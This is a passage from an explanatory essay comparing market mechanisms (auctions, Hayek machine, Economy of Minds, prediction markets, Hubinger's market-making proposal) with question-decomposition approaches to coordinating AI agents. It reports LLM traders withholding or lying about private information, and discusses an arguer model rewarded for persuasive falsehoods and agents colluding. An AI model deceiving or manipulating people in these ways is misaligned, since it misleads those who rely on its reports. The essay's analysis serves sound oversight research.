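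Fisch and colleagues tested checks of this kind. Searching the documents and examining the results reduced the error in predicting a specialist's success by 38 per cent, compared with a quick estimate based on similar past questions. Looking at the first 20 tokens of a model's reasoning on mathematics problems reduced the error by the same proportion. Some of this improvement came from using a better predictor. In a third test, a better predictor with no extra information reduced the error by 26 per cent.

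These results support Fradkin and Krishnan's view that agents can know things a buyer does not, but the specialist has to do some work to learn them. A central router could run the same checks if the specialist let it see the documents, so the case for bidding is strongest when the documents' owner won't allow that access. One drawback of letting specialists decide for themselves whether to check is that, if its rivals' estimates are poor, a specialist that checks carefully can increase its own profit at the others' expense.

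### Agents that trade for their owners

Experimental marketplaces put agents in the position of Hayek's traders, because the agents have different owners who want different things. In Microsoft's simulation, Magentic Marketplace, some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes experiments on how much people gain from such a market and how vulnerable it is to manipulation and bias. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a small market with real goods, Claude agents traded employees' belongings. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones.

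Negotiated prices can mislead anyone who reads them as information about tasks. If a strong negotiator can get $5 for work that a weak one would do equally well for $3, part of the difference reflects skill at haggling. A buyer can reduce this problem by using sealed bids and a fixed payment rule, as Chen, Xin and colleagues do, instead of letting agents bargain.

### Mixing bids with records

Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that people should "probably not yet" replace their routing rules with a market. They propose a compromise called a *scoring auction*, which governments and companies use when they care about quality as well as price. Agents still bid, but the centre adjusts each bid using what it knows about the bidder.

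Suppose a task is worth $5. One agent asks for $0.30 and claims a 95 per cent chance of success, and another asks for $0.60 and claims 80 per cent. If both claims are accurate, the first bid yields an average gain of 0.95 × $4.70, or $4.47, and the second yields $3.52. But if the first agent has succeeded only 60 per cent of the time after making such claims, its bid is worth only $2.82, and the second should win.

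*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system along these lines. A planner splits a question into steps, agents state their confidence in each step, and the centre corrects these figures using past results before choosing. The system scored 71.9 per cent on a large set of exam questions, compared with 69.3 per cent for the best competing router. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, it beat the stronger of its two models by about one problem. It did not beat the best alternative on scientific programming, probably because the centre had learned its corrections from programming contests. Corrections learned on one kind of work did not transfer well to another, much as the GPT models' bias changed on harder tasks.

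A scoring auction works like a market only to the extent that the agents' bids are informative. If an agent's stated chances of success don't distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't, the centre should ignore them and rely on the agent's record, which makes the auction a more complicated central router. The centre can give more weight to informative estimates, and the agents' local knowledge then affects who gets the work. Training could make the estimates more informative, and Fradkin and Krishnan argue that developers should train models to predict their own success as well as to solve tasks.

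Coase's question about the cost of using a market also applies to AI agents. In Alazraki and colleagues' system, the auctions took less than 1 per cent of the total computing cost, because the tasks were long and the plans short. In Gemp and colleagues' research market, the central assessor accounted for nearly half the cost. In their two-document test, the assessor cost about 17 times as much as the work it helped assign. Auctions are therefore easier to justify for large jobs than for the small subquestions at the bottom of a decomposition tree.

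Handing over a half-finished job also creates extra work, as in Ought's relay, because the new agent has to catch up. A reader who commented on Fradkin and Krishnan's account pointed out that the agent already doing the job can therefore be the best choice for the next step, even if another could do that step more cheaply from a fresh start. The reader suggested auctioning whole phases of work instead of single subtasks and including the cost of catching up in each bid.

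## Whether payments between agents can replace a planner

In most of these auctions, somebody decided what the tasks were before anyone bid. An older line of research is about whether agents can also work out the sequence of steps by paying one another. Each agent pays the one that acted before it, and the agent that finishes the job receives the reward for success. The others earn money by leaving the work in a state that another agent will pay to take over, so in principle nobody has to plan the sequence.

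### How a reward travels backwards

If a job takes twenty steps and is rewarded only at the end, it is hard to tell which of the earlier steps deserve credit. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a solution for systems of many simple rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a *strength*, which works like a bank balance. When the conditions of several rules hold, each bids a fraction of its strength and the highest bidders act. A rule that acts pays its bid to the rules that set up its condition. Holland compared the rules to middlemen, who stay in business by taking in at least as much from customers as they pay suppliers.

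Suppose three rules always act in the same order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength, and the third earns 50 from outside. In the first run, the third rule pays 10 to the second and earns 50, which raises its strength to 140, while the other two break even. In the second run, the third rule pays the second 14, so the second gains 4. In the third run, the second rule pays the first 10.4, so the first gains 0.4. Credit therefore reaches the first rule without the system keeping a record of the sequence.

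Other things being equal, rules with narrower conditions bid more, so a special-case rule tends to outbid a general one where both apply. This gives local knowledge some priority. The general rule also benefits, because it avoids paying to act in a case it would have got wrong.

Credit moves back only one step per run, so the system learns long sequences slowly. Holland's remedy was to add a general rule, such as "going home", that stays active throughout the sequence. Because this rule is active when the reward arrives, it can pass credit to the rule that started the journey the next time they both act. This restores a little of the planner's role, since one rule now represents the whole plan.

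### Baum's Hayek machine

Holland's method rarely produced stable chains of more than a few rules. The computer scientist Eric Baum blamed the method's property rights. Rules that were active when a reward arrived shared it, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if its action did harm. In the 1990s, Baum's paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* described an alternative called Hayek, an artificial economy of small computer programs.

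Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, built a later version on three principles: everything belongs to some agent, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

The machine gives everything an owner by auctioning the entire puzzle, in its current state, to one agent at a time. Each agent tries its program on a copy of the puzzle, estimates what the result would be worth, and bids that amount or its whole wealth, whichever is less. The winner pays the previous owner, makes its moves, and collects any reward and the next winner's bid. An owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding the other agents, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Rich agents create mutated copies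 of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. The machine removes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

One solution to a puzzle from Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, took five auctions. The winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the final reward was 13. The third winner paid 9.2 for the puzzle and sold it for 13.7. The bids rose as the agents got closer to the solution, although no agent had a plan for reaching it. Across several runs, the machine solved 15 of the game's 40 puzzles.

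The machine's best results came from Blocks World, where agents had to copy a tower of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time and earned nothing until the copy was complete. In the best run, it solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200-block towers, using sequences of hundreds of agents. Competing methods managed no more than eight blocks. Baum and Durdanovic had supplied a function that counted the correctly placed blocks, but the machine could handle towers of about 50 blocks without it. On Rubik's Cube, it stalled with the cube about half solved.

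Baum and Durdanovic also tested the effects of breaking their own rules. Choosing each winner at random, with better odds for higher bids, limited the machine to six-block problems. When agents could create money, they did so and stopped cooperating. When taxes drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed. These tests are good evidence that the payment design mattered, because the programs and puzzles stayed the same.

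Other researchers had trouble getting similar results. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version with some changes and, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, called keeping it stable "an art". Their machine typically stalled at towers of five blocks. When they started it with five agents that could already solve any tower, it reached 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. Letting new agents enter slowed it considerably, probably because newcomers always won their auctions and disrupted a working team.

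Baum and Durdanovic left open the problem closest to Hayek's essay. They imagined an "information economy" in which agents buy and sell information, and said they had not worked out how to build one. Their first principle suggests why it would be difficult, because many agents can own the same fact at once, unlike a puzzle, which can have only one owner at a time.

### How Economy of Minds works

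*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces Baum's small programs with language models. All agents in a population run on the same model, which receives no further training. Each agent consists of a *trigger* prompt for deciding whether to act in the current situation, a second prompt with instructions for how to act, a fixed bid, and a balance of virtual money.

At each step, every agent checks its trigger. Among the agents whose triggers are met, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the system itself, called the "house".

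Suppose agent A bids 2, wins and breaks a problem into steps. Agent B then bids 5, wins, solves the problem and earns a reward of 10. A paid 2 to the house and received 5 from B, so it gains 3. B paid 5 and received 10, so it gains 5. These gains and the 2 kept by the house add up to the reward of 10.

If B's answer is wrong, B loses 5 but A still gains 3. A can profit this way only until B goes bankrupt. After that, A must leave its work in a state that some other agent will pay for. If A's work triggers no other agent, A loses its 2 immediately.

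Between tasks, the system charges rent and removes agents that have run out of money. It replaces them either by varying a rich agent's prompts, which Qi and colleagues call *exploitation*, or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct its mistakes, which they call *exploration*.

A fixed rule sets each agent's bid the first time its trigger fires. The bid is the highest competing bid plus a small premium, which guarantees the newcomer one trial, and it never changes. Suppose the best agent for some situation bids 5, and acting well there brings in 7 on average. A newcomer that acts equally well enters at 5.1 and gains an average of 1.9 each time it wins. Later newcomers enter at 5.2, 5.3 and so on, until the bids approach 7. An agent that bids 7.1 loses money on average and eventually disappears.

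The surviving bids therefore approximate what an action is worth, even though no agent has estimated it. This is the most Hayekian feature of the system. Qi and colleagues prove that it works in the long run if situations recur, average payoffs stay the same and good newcomers keep arriving. Their experiments were short by comparison, with 100 training problems in mathematics and 30 in finance. They also prove that bankruptcy eventually removes an agent that always overbids, but colluding agents can survive if they do not lose money as a group.

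Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model set the bids, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland did, but neither worked as well as the fixed rule. This is consistent with Fradkin and Krishnan's finding that models judge their own chances poorly. However, the fixed rule makes the system less like a market. Baum's agents bid more for a puzzle that was nearly solved, whereas agents under the fixed rule can only answer yes or no and offer the same amount every time. Gemp and colleagues object that such agents "are not economic actors" because they don't adjust their behavior to make money.

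### What the experiments found

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of work. They restricted the agents so that none could easily do a whole job alone. In mathematics, for example, planners, executors and verifiers could each write only a short passage at a time, and in finance each agent had one tool. They usually compared the system with an unrestricted agent that could use every tool and attempt the whole task.

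| Test | Economy of Minds | Unrestricted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 57.0% best run, 43.9% mean | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 60% in the main run, 52.5% mean | 45% |
| Scientific research | 20% best run, 8.5% mean | 5% best run, 1.8% mean |
| Accelerator design (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | $657 best run, $673 mean | $930 |

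The mathematics result is the most likely to mislead. The restricted agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, started at 15.9 per cent. The paper's introduction and main results table give their score after training as 57.0 per cent, but a later table shows that this was the best run and that the mean was 43.9. Training clearly helped them a great deal, but on average they still scored eight points below one unrestricted copy of the same model. The unrestricted score, 51.9 per cent, is an officially reported figure, not one that Qi and colleagues measured under matching conditions.

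On the 20-question finance test, the population's score rose from 45 to 60 per cent, or three more correct answers. A debate among single-tool agents and a group of unrestricted agents that improved by sharing experience each scored 50 per cent. On the scientific test, which also had 20 questions, the population's best score was 20 per cent, or four correct answers, against one for the experience-sharing group. Qi and colleagues took the best and mean scores over versions of the population saved during training, so the best score benefits from picking whichever version happened to score highest.

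The accelerator task was to arrange calculations on a computer chip to reduce energy use multiplied by running time. The population scored 39.3, about 9 per cent better than the unrestricted agent. An established method that used no language model scored 80.2, so switching to a language model accounted for about nine-tenths of the population's improvement over that method.

In the data-transfer task, agents rewrote a program to send data between cloud services more cheaply. Transfers with the initial program cost about $1,035. The agents reduced this to $673 on average over three attempts, while a single evolving coding agent reached $930. The agents took 30 episodes, compared with 300 iterations for the single agent, but one episode could include more than twenty steps.

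None of these comparisons shows how much computing the gains required. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), published by the Kempner Institute at Harvard, where some of the researchers work, reports that the team still plans to compare a group of agents with a stronger model, and with a single model given more time, using the same amount of computing for each.

### The missing planner

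Qi and colleagues present the system as an alternative to a central orchestrator, but they did not test it against one. The natural comparison would have been an orchestrator with the same restricted agents, tools and training problems. They compared the system with unrestricted agents, a debate, repeated sampling and specialised search methods. Zhou and colleagues, and Gemp and colleagues, both tested their auctions against central systems that used the same models.

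A theorem in the paper compares the auction with an ideal coordinator that always picks the best agent. The auction's choices become nearly as good as the coordinator's if every agent's bid comes close to the value of letting that agent act, in every situation it may meet. Each agent in the experiments has one fixed bid for all situations, so the theorem describes a goal more than the actual system.

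The experiments also kept more planning than the phrase "without centralized control" suggests. In four of the five tasks, the designers included agents whose role was to plan. The designers also wrote the starting prompts, chose the rewards, restricted which agents could finish the job in some tasks, and set the order of the training problems. Mathematics agents that started with easy problems finished at about 57 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent for those that started with hard ones.

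The payments replaced the scheduler, the part of an orchestrator that decides who works next. In one scientific task, the auctions produced ten steps, in which executors and verifiers repeatedly took turns. In a later task, they produced three steps: plan, execute, answer. Nobody had written either sequence in advance. But an agent still had to think of a way to divide the problem, as somebody does at the top of a question tree.

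A question tree also has branches, whereas these auctions produce a single line of agents. If five helpers each supply part of an answer, a rule that pays only the previous agent would work only if the helpers were put in order and each passed credit back. Holland's method avoids the ordering by dividing a payment equally among several suppliers, but a useless contribution then earns as much as a decisive one.

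### How little the agents knew separately

John quotes Yilun Du, the senior researcher on the project, as saying that prices let agents with partial information learn who has useful tools. The agents differed in their prompts, tools and roles, but they had little private knowledge. They shared one model, so they had learned the same facts, and the system showed them the same record of the work so far.

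Whoever runs Economy of Minds can read every agent's prompt, so a central program could have held them all. Hayek's planning board, by contrast, lacks what the shipper and the estate agent know. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when every agent runs on the same model, one copy of that model can reproduce the whole team's work by switching prompts and keeping a single record. It would produce each possible conversation with the same probability as the team, often at lower cost.

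The fixed bids would also reward local knowledge poorly. Suppose an agent playing the pharmacist in the hospital example bids 3 and writes in the shared record that the new bags don't fit one ward's pumps. It profits only if this note triggers an agent that bids more than 3. If that agent would have acted next anyway, its bid would have been the same, so the pharmacist earns no more for the discovery than for a useless remark. In Baum's machine, the next bidder could have offered more if it recognised the discovery's value.

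### Prices, selection or variety

Qi and colleagues argue that the economy, and not just the number of agents, produced the gains. To test this, they removed parts of the finance system one at a time.

| Finance system | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, less than one question on a 20-question test. Removing either way of writing new prompts lowered it far more, to below the 45 per cent the population had scored before training. In mathematics, multiplying the rent by ten or changing the size of the rewards lowered the mean by only two to five points. The system seems to depend much more on replacing and improving its prompts than on auctions or exact prices.

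The same explanation seems to hold for the scientific agents. One executor began with four general instructions, such as to show the algebra and check the units. During 40 training tasks, its descendants acquired eight more detailed ones, such as to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substitute the result back into the original equations. This family contributed to nine of the eleven successes. As the executors took over more of the checking, the verifiers often judged they had nothing to add, and some sequences became shorter.

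On this evidence, variety matters less. The finance population already had all its tools when it scored 45 per cent, the same as the single agent. Single-tool agents that debated reached 50 per cent without a market. The choice of six models may have helped in Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, but in this study every agent used the same model. Specialising did have some value. When the researchers added an agent with all the finance tools, it did not displace the specialists, whose number continued to grow.

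Payments could still have contributed indirectly by identifying agents whose prompts were worth copying. An agent that does early work for others to build on never receives the final reward, so a count of rewards would overlook it. An experiment could measure this contribution by keeping the prompt-writing but choosing which agents to copy by another rule, such as how often each had taken part in a success. The researchers' tests do not include that comparison.

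During the final tests, the agents made no payments. The researchers froze the population, and at each step the highest bidder among the agents whose triggers fired did the work. The bids then served as a priority list, which any central program could follow.

The gains therefore probably came mainly from selection over many trials, with payments as one way of deciding what to select. A question tree could use the same method without becoming a market. The planner could keep a score for each way of splitting questions, raise the scores of those that led to good answers, and revise the rest. It would need many past questions with graded answers.

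## How to pay for answers that nobody can check

Somebody has to grade those answers, and payments between agents also depend on a grader. In the auctions for software tasks, tests showed whether a fix worked, and Lean checked the proofs on Prove2Me. *Settlement* is the event or judgement that decides who gets paid in a market. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification for questions that no single person can judge, such as how to set economic policy. A market in answers to those questions has no obvious way to settle.

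### Selling an answer

Even an answer that people can check is hard to sell. Kenneth Arrow, one of the team theorists, pointed out that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The pharmacist would have had trouble selling the hospital managers the news about the pumps, because describing it would have given it away, and anybody can claim to know something important without saying what it is.

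*Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that sellers can't avoid this problem by hiding the content, because buyers will then pay only what the average piece of information is worth. Suppose half the tips for sale are worth $100 and the rest are worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50, so anyone who has to spend $60 to find a good tip gives up, and the share of worthless tips grows.

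An answer is also expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so the first buyer can resell it for less than it cost to find. A question tree has neither problem, because its helpers share what they find for free.

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the buyer read the answer and then making it forget, a remedy that suits software better than people. In their simulated market, a buyer agent with a question and a budget posts a request, and vendor agents reply with whole passages and prices. The buyer agent reads the passages and pays for the ones it wants, and the system erases the rest from its memory. If a purchase raises a further question, the agent can post that too, so the questions form a tree.

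The vendors held passages from 725 research papers, and each test question had one passage known to answer it. GPT-4 bought only that passage about 17 per cent more often when it could read before buying than when it saw only titles. The agent also got more for its money when it could inspect passages. Without inspection, its answers stopped improving once it had spent about $50. Llama 2 was reluctant to buy low-priced information, and GPT-3.5 often bought the same information twice unless it first debated the purchase with itself. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may buy more sensibly.

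Forgetting protects the seller, but the buyer still has to recognise a good answer. A buyer can fairly easily tell whether a passage addresses a question, but will find it much harder to tell whether the passage is true. The prices in this market also didn't reflect anybody's knowledge, because a formula set them from the authors' citation counts and the vendors could not change them.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the scheme by letting the buyer ask the market another question before deciding on a passage, such as whether the passage is reliable. The buyer creates a second buyer to inspect the replies, and that buyer can do the same. The result resembles HCH, except that the answers are bought on a market. The last buyer in the chain still has to judge an answer without help.

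### How a prediction market pays

In a prediction market, nobody has to buy information from a trader, because the trader can profit by betting on it. But an ordinary market needs someone to take the other side of each bet, and few people would trade on a question as small as whether one ward's pumps fit a bag. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this problem by adding an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone.

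The payments follow his *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which adapts an older formula for grading single forecasts. A trader who moves the price from p to q receives

b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

The sponsor of the market chooses b, which determines how much money is at stake. With b at 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 buys 84.7 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. The contracts cost $51.10 altogether, because the price rises from 50 to 70 cents during the purchase. The trader earns $33.60 if the event happens and loses the $51.10 if it doesn't.

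Under the rule, a trader who cares only about this one trade expects to earn the most by moving the price to their honest estimate. Someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent expects to earn $8.20 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7. Stopping at 0.6 would earn only $6.10 on average, and moving it to 0.9 would lose $7.10 on average. If a second trader then moves the price from 0.7 to 0.9 and the event happens, that trader earns $25.10. Together, the two earn exactly what one trader would have earned by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9. A sponsor who opens the market at 0.5 therefore can't lose more than $69.30, however many people trade.

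### When prices pool what traders know

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had language models trade under this rule, also with b at 100. In the easiest of his four puzzles, three traders each learn whether sales were good in one of three countries, and the contract pays if sales were good in at least two. The first trader sees good sales and moves the price to 0.75. After seeing bad sales, that trader would have moved it to 0.25, so the others can work out what the first trader saw. The second trader also saw good sales and moves the price to 1, so the traders reach the correct price without sending any messages.

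Economic theory predicts that perfectly rational traders will always reach the answer if the contract is *separable*. Roughly, this means that whenever the price leaves the answer open, at least one trader has information that gives them a reason to trade. The contract between the two agents who each knew about one connector was not separable, so its price would have stayed at 50 cents.

All four of Galanis's puzzles meet the condition, but the hardest requires much more reasoning. Each trader sees the sales results for two of three countries, and the contract pays only if exactly two of the three had good sales. All three did. The first two traders each see two good results and leave the price at 0.5. The third trader can find the answer only by working out that the second would have moved the price if the result the third can't see had been bad.

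Galanis first ran these markets in January 2026 with eight fairly small or older models, then in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

| Puzzle | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

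On the hardest puzzle, two-thirds of the April markets ended close to 0.5, where the price is useless. The stronger models improved on the full January group mainly by being confidently wrong less often, in 10.4 per cent of markets instead of 30.3. Even stronger models have come out since and may manage the extra step of reasoning.

A centre using a question tree would have solved this puzzle at once by asking two honest helpers what they had seen, because any two of the traders hold all three results between them. Galanis let the traders post public comments in half the markets, but this made no difference to accuracy. In the January markets, the traders' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and they often withheld what they had seen or lied about it. Competing for profit gives traders a reason to do this that helpers with a shared goal don't have.

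Human traders also pool information imperfectly. Galanis cites Page and Siemroth, who analyzed 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

Some markets fail because people have to act before they see a price. *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms* (Vives, 2007) considers many small firms that each decide how much to produce from a private estimate of demand. Suppose half of them guess high and make 12 tonnes, half guess low and make 8, and the right amount is 10. Total output is right, but if making x tonnes costs x²/2, the average firm spends 52 instead of 50. The waste disappears if each extra tonne costs the same to make. Vives also shows that a large market of this kind does as well as a team whose members share one goal but can't share what they know, so it does as well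 as Arrow's silent managers but no better.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all the available information, nobody could profit from gathering more, so nobody would pay to gather it. Hanson's rule partly avoids this problem because the sponsor pays for discoveries. With b at 100 and the price at 0.5, the first trader to learn the truth can earn up to $69.30, so research is worthwhile if it costs less than that, but the second trader to learn it earns nothing.

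Markets of AI traders have an added weakness because the traders tend to be wrong together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports on ten agents that traded on 50 questions under Hanson's rule. The agents were all right or all wrong far more often than independent traders would have been, and they failed together on the hard questions. If the errors of any two traders had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten traders would reduce error less than averaging two independent ones. A market among copies of one model may have heavy trading but very little independent opinion.

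Finally, some questions have answers that can be checked only after many years. If money earns 5 per cent a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so anyone who reads the price as a probability will think a certain event is only 61 per cent likely. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment on paying traders interest while they wait, with ten agents running on GPT-5.2 as the traders. In pilot runs, agents told to be cautious hardly traded and put most or all of their money elsewhere, so the researcher left them out.

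### Forecasting what a judge will decide

When no event will settle a question, forecasters can be paid for predicting somebody's judgement of it. One of Christiano's variants of HCH used a market's prediction of what a person would say. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a similar trial that a group of researchers ran with people in 2019. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes estimating how strongly she would end up believing each one. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She investigated eight of the claims, chosen at random, and the organisers paid forecasters according to how much they had beaten the group's average.

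The forecasters did not know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to work on all of them. One judge who investigates ten claims could in principle give forecasters a reason to answer honestly about a hundred.

Nineteen people already interested in forecasting predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well. Their combined score was about the same as for giving a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happened. Her three-minute guesses scored as badly as giving such an event about 5 per cent, and a second group, recruited from an online job site, did no better. The good forecasts cost 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand, but most of their value came from the first two predictions on each claim. If two forecasters had been enough, the cost would have been closer to an eighth of hers. However, the first to answer was often one of the best, so another pair might not have done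 as well.

The trial measured agreement with Van Nostrand, which is the same as accuracy only if she was right. Her verdicts were highly consistent when she re-examined them later, but they could still have been wrong. Before reaching them, she had also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their opinions removed, so the forecasters may have influenced the conclusions they were predicting.

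Using one judge for many questions also raises the stakes on each. If the judge checks one question in twenty, the sponsor has to multiply the payments by twenty to keep the average reward the same. The trader who risked $51.10 in the earlier example would then risk $1,022. Hayek's complaint about managers who could not bear a loss applies even more to AI agents, which usually own nothing.

### Paying for arguments that change a judge's mind

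Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training two models together, a predictor and an arguer. Given a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the chance that a person will say yes at the end of the procedure. The arguer then writes whatever will move the person's opinion furthest from that estimate. The predictor revises its estimate after reading the argument, and the two repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing. Training rewards the predictor for matching the person's final view and the arguer for each shift in opinion. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the arguer.

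Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can influence the event being traded. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 60 cents, the trader can earn 40 cents per contract by buying and then making the event certain, or 60 cents by selling and then making it impossible. If the price has settled, no such action is left. For the arguer, the event is the person's verdict and the actions are arguments, so a settled price estimates what the person would think after hearing everything relevant.

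In the hospital, the predictor might start 90 per cent sure that the managers will approve the new bags. An arguer that has read the ward records can earn most by bringing up the pumps. Hubinger's scheme therefore rewards important remarks that nobody asked for, which a question tree tends to lose.

But the arguer is rewarded for changing the person's mind, whether or not the argument is true. Hubinger hoped that a later argument would expose each false one, particularly if the arguer could question its earlier self. He conceded, though, that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after every rebuttal. One commenter imagined a first message that persuades the person to stop reading. The arguer also has to be *myopic*, optimizing only for the current step, or it will release information in small pieces to collect more rewards.

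Another commenter doubted that the estimates would settle at all. Suppose the judge must estimate how many of a thousand coins show heads and can look at only one coin at a time. Each coin the arguer reveals moves the judge's estimate by half a head. If the predictor gave the true total from the start, an arguer that revealed every coin would earn nothing, so it does better by revealing coins unpredictably. Hubinger replied that an arguer that plans around the predictor isn't myopic in the sense he needs. He added that it was still "pretty unknown" whether training could produce one that is.

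In the comments, Hubinger suggested letting the arguer cite the predictor's own answers, which makes the scheme a form of question decomposition. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers, and the question is the sum of eight. The arguer could cite the predictor's answers that the first four numbers come to 20 and the last four to 31, so the total must be 51. The judge checks that one addition, and other training questions test the two halves. But the support can be circular, just as copies in HCH can all repeat one another's answer. The predictor could support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and support that by citing the first.

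Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with no person in it. One copy of a model gave a judgement and a probability, and another copy argued against it, for up to ten judgements. Models from the Qwen family gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the test. The GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and two open GPT models did worse on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues measured these changes against the model's first answer, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer. They also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, and every question had a known answer, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work on questions that nobody can check.

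### Letting the last trader settle the market

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that needs no separate judge. Agents report probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, such as 4 per cent. The final report is then used in place of the true answer. The last few agents get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much closer they moved the estimate to the final report.

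In the example with b at 100, the trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.7 bought 84.7 contracts for $51.10. If the final report is 0.9, each contract pays 90 cents, and the trader makes a profit of $25.20. If the final report is 0.5, the trader loses $8.70.

The last agent's report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because that agent has seen all the earlier reports as well as its own evidence. But it must not come too soon after the agent whose pay it decides. Suppose an agent's evidence puts the chance at 49 per cent, but different evidence would have put it at 99. If the next agent is the last and knows almost nothing, the first can report 99 per cent, and the next will believe it and report nearly the same. The two then agree with great confidence, and under a simple payment for agreement the first agent earns far more than it would by telling the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues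 prove that an agent earns the most by reporting honestly if enough agents with their own evidence report between it and the last agent, because their reports remove the effect of a lie.

Collusion is harder to rule out. If all the agents repeat the same number, none improves on the others and they all earn nothing, so honest reporting pays better. But the agents could all swap yes and no, and the payments would not reveal it.

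The proof assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have separate evidence, so that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of one model are very unlikely to meet the last condition. If they all rely on the same faulty database, the final agent will repeat the database's error. The market will then pay the agents that made this error and fine any that noticed it.

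Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments but called for them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of the whole idea. It compares an ordinary market that settles at its own closing price to a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines what a contract is worth. One such market correctly forecast 75 per cent of a set of attempts to repeat scientific experiments, but its organisers decided to settle at the closing price only after the experiments had fallen behind schedule. The traders had thought they were betting on the results, so their success is not evidence for the method.

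### The judge's limits return

The person who settles a market has the same limits as the person at the top of a question tree. If Van Nostrand could not tell a good history from a bad one, better forecasts of her opinion would not help. Hubinger's predictor learns to predict what a person would believe, including any mistakes the person would never notice. It might have to predict a view that people would take centuries to reach if the question were as hard as judging liberal democracy would have been in 1690. Hubinger said he couldn't tell what the predictor would do then.

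A market can still improve the evidence the judge sees. Van Nostrand began each investigation with sources that other people had found, and Hubinger's arguer searches for whatever the judge has missed. This helps because many of the failures in question trees came from facts that never reached the top. A judge who would never have thought of pumps can easily understand a note about them. A market helps much less when the judge can't follow the evidence even after seeing it.

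### A price gives no reasons

A question tree records who answered each question, so a reviewer can follow the answers down to a mistake. A market records who moved the price, when and by how much, but traders don't have to explain their trades.

Forecasters often leave out their reasons even when they publish a report. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* gives the example of fifty expert forecasters who studied the origins of covid. Their report listed the kinds of evidence they used, such as base rates and the views of intelligence agencies, but not the evidence itself. Ten of the fifty disagreed with the rest, and readers can't tell whether those ten knew something the others didn't.

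A market's sponsor can ask traders for their reasons, as the organisers did in 2019, but traders have mixed feelings about giving them. Those organisers complained that competitive scoring discourages people from helping one another, and Galanis's agents kept the fuller account to themselves. Helpers in a tree can also write misleading explanations, but they don't lose money by writing good ones.

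Managers can use a price to decide where to look, even if it comes without reasons. At the hospital, a low price on a contract that paid out if the new bags saved money would have shown that somebody disagreed with the tree's answer, and the managers could then have asked the staff on the wards.
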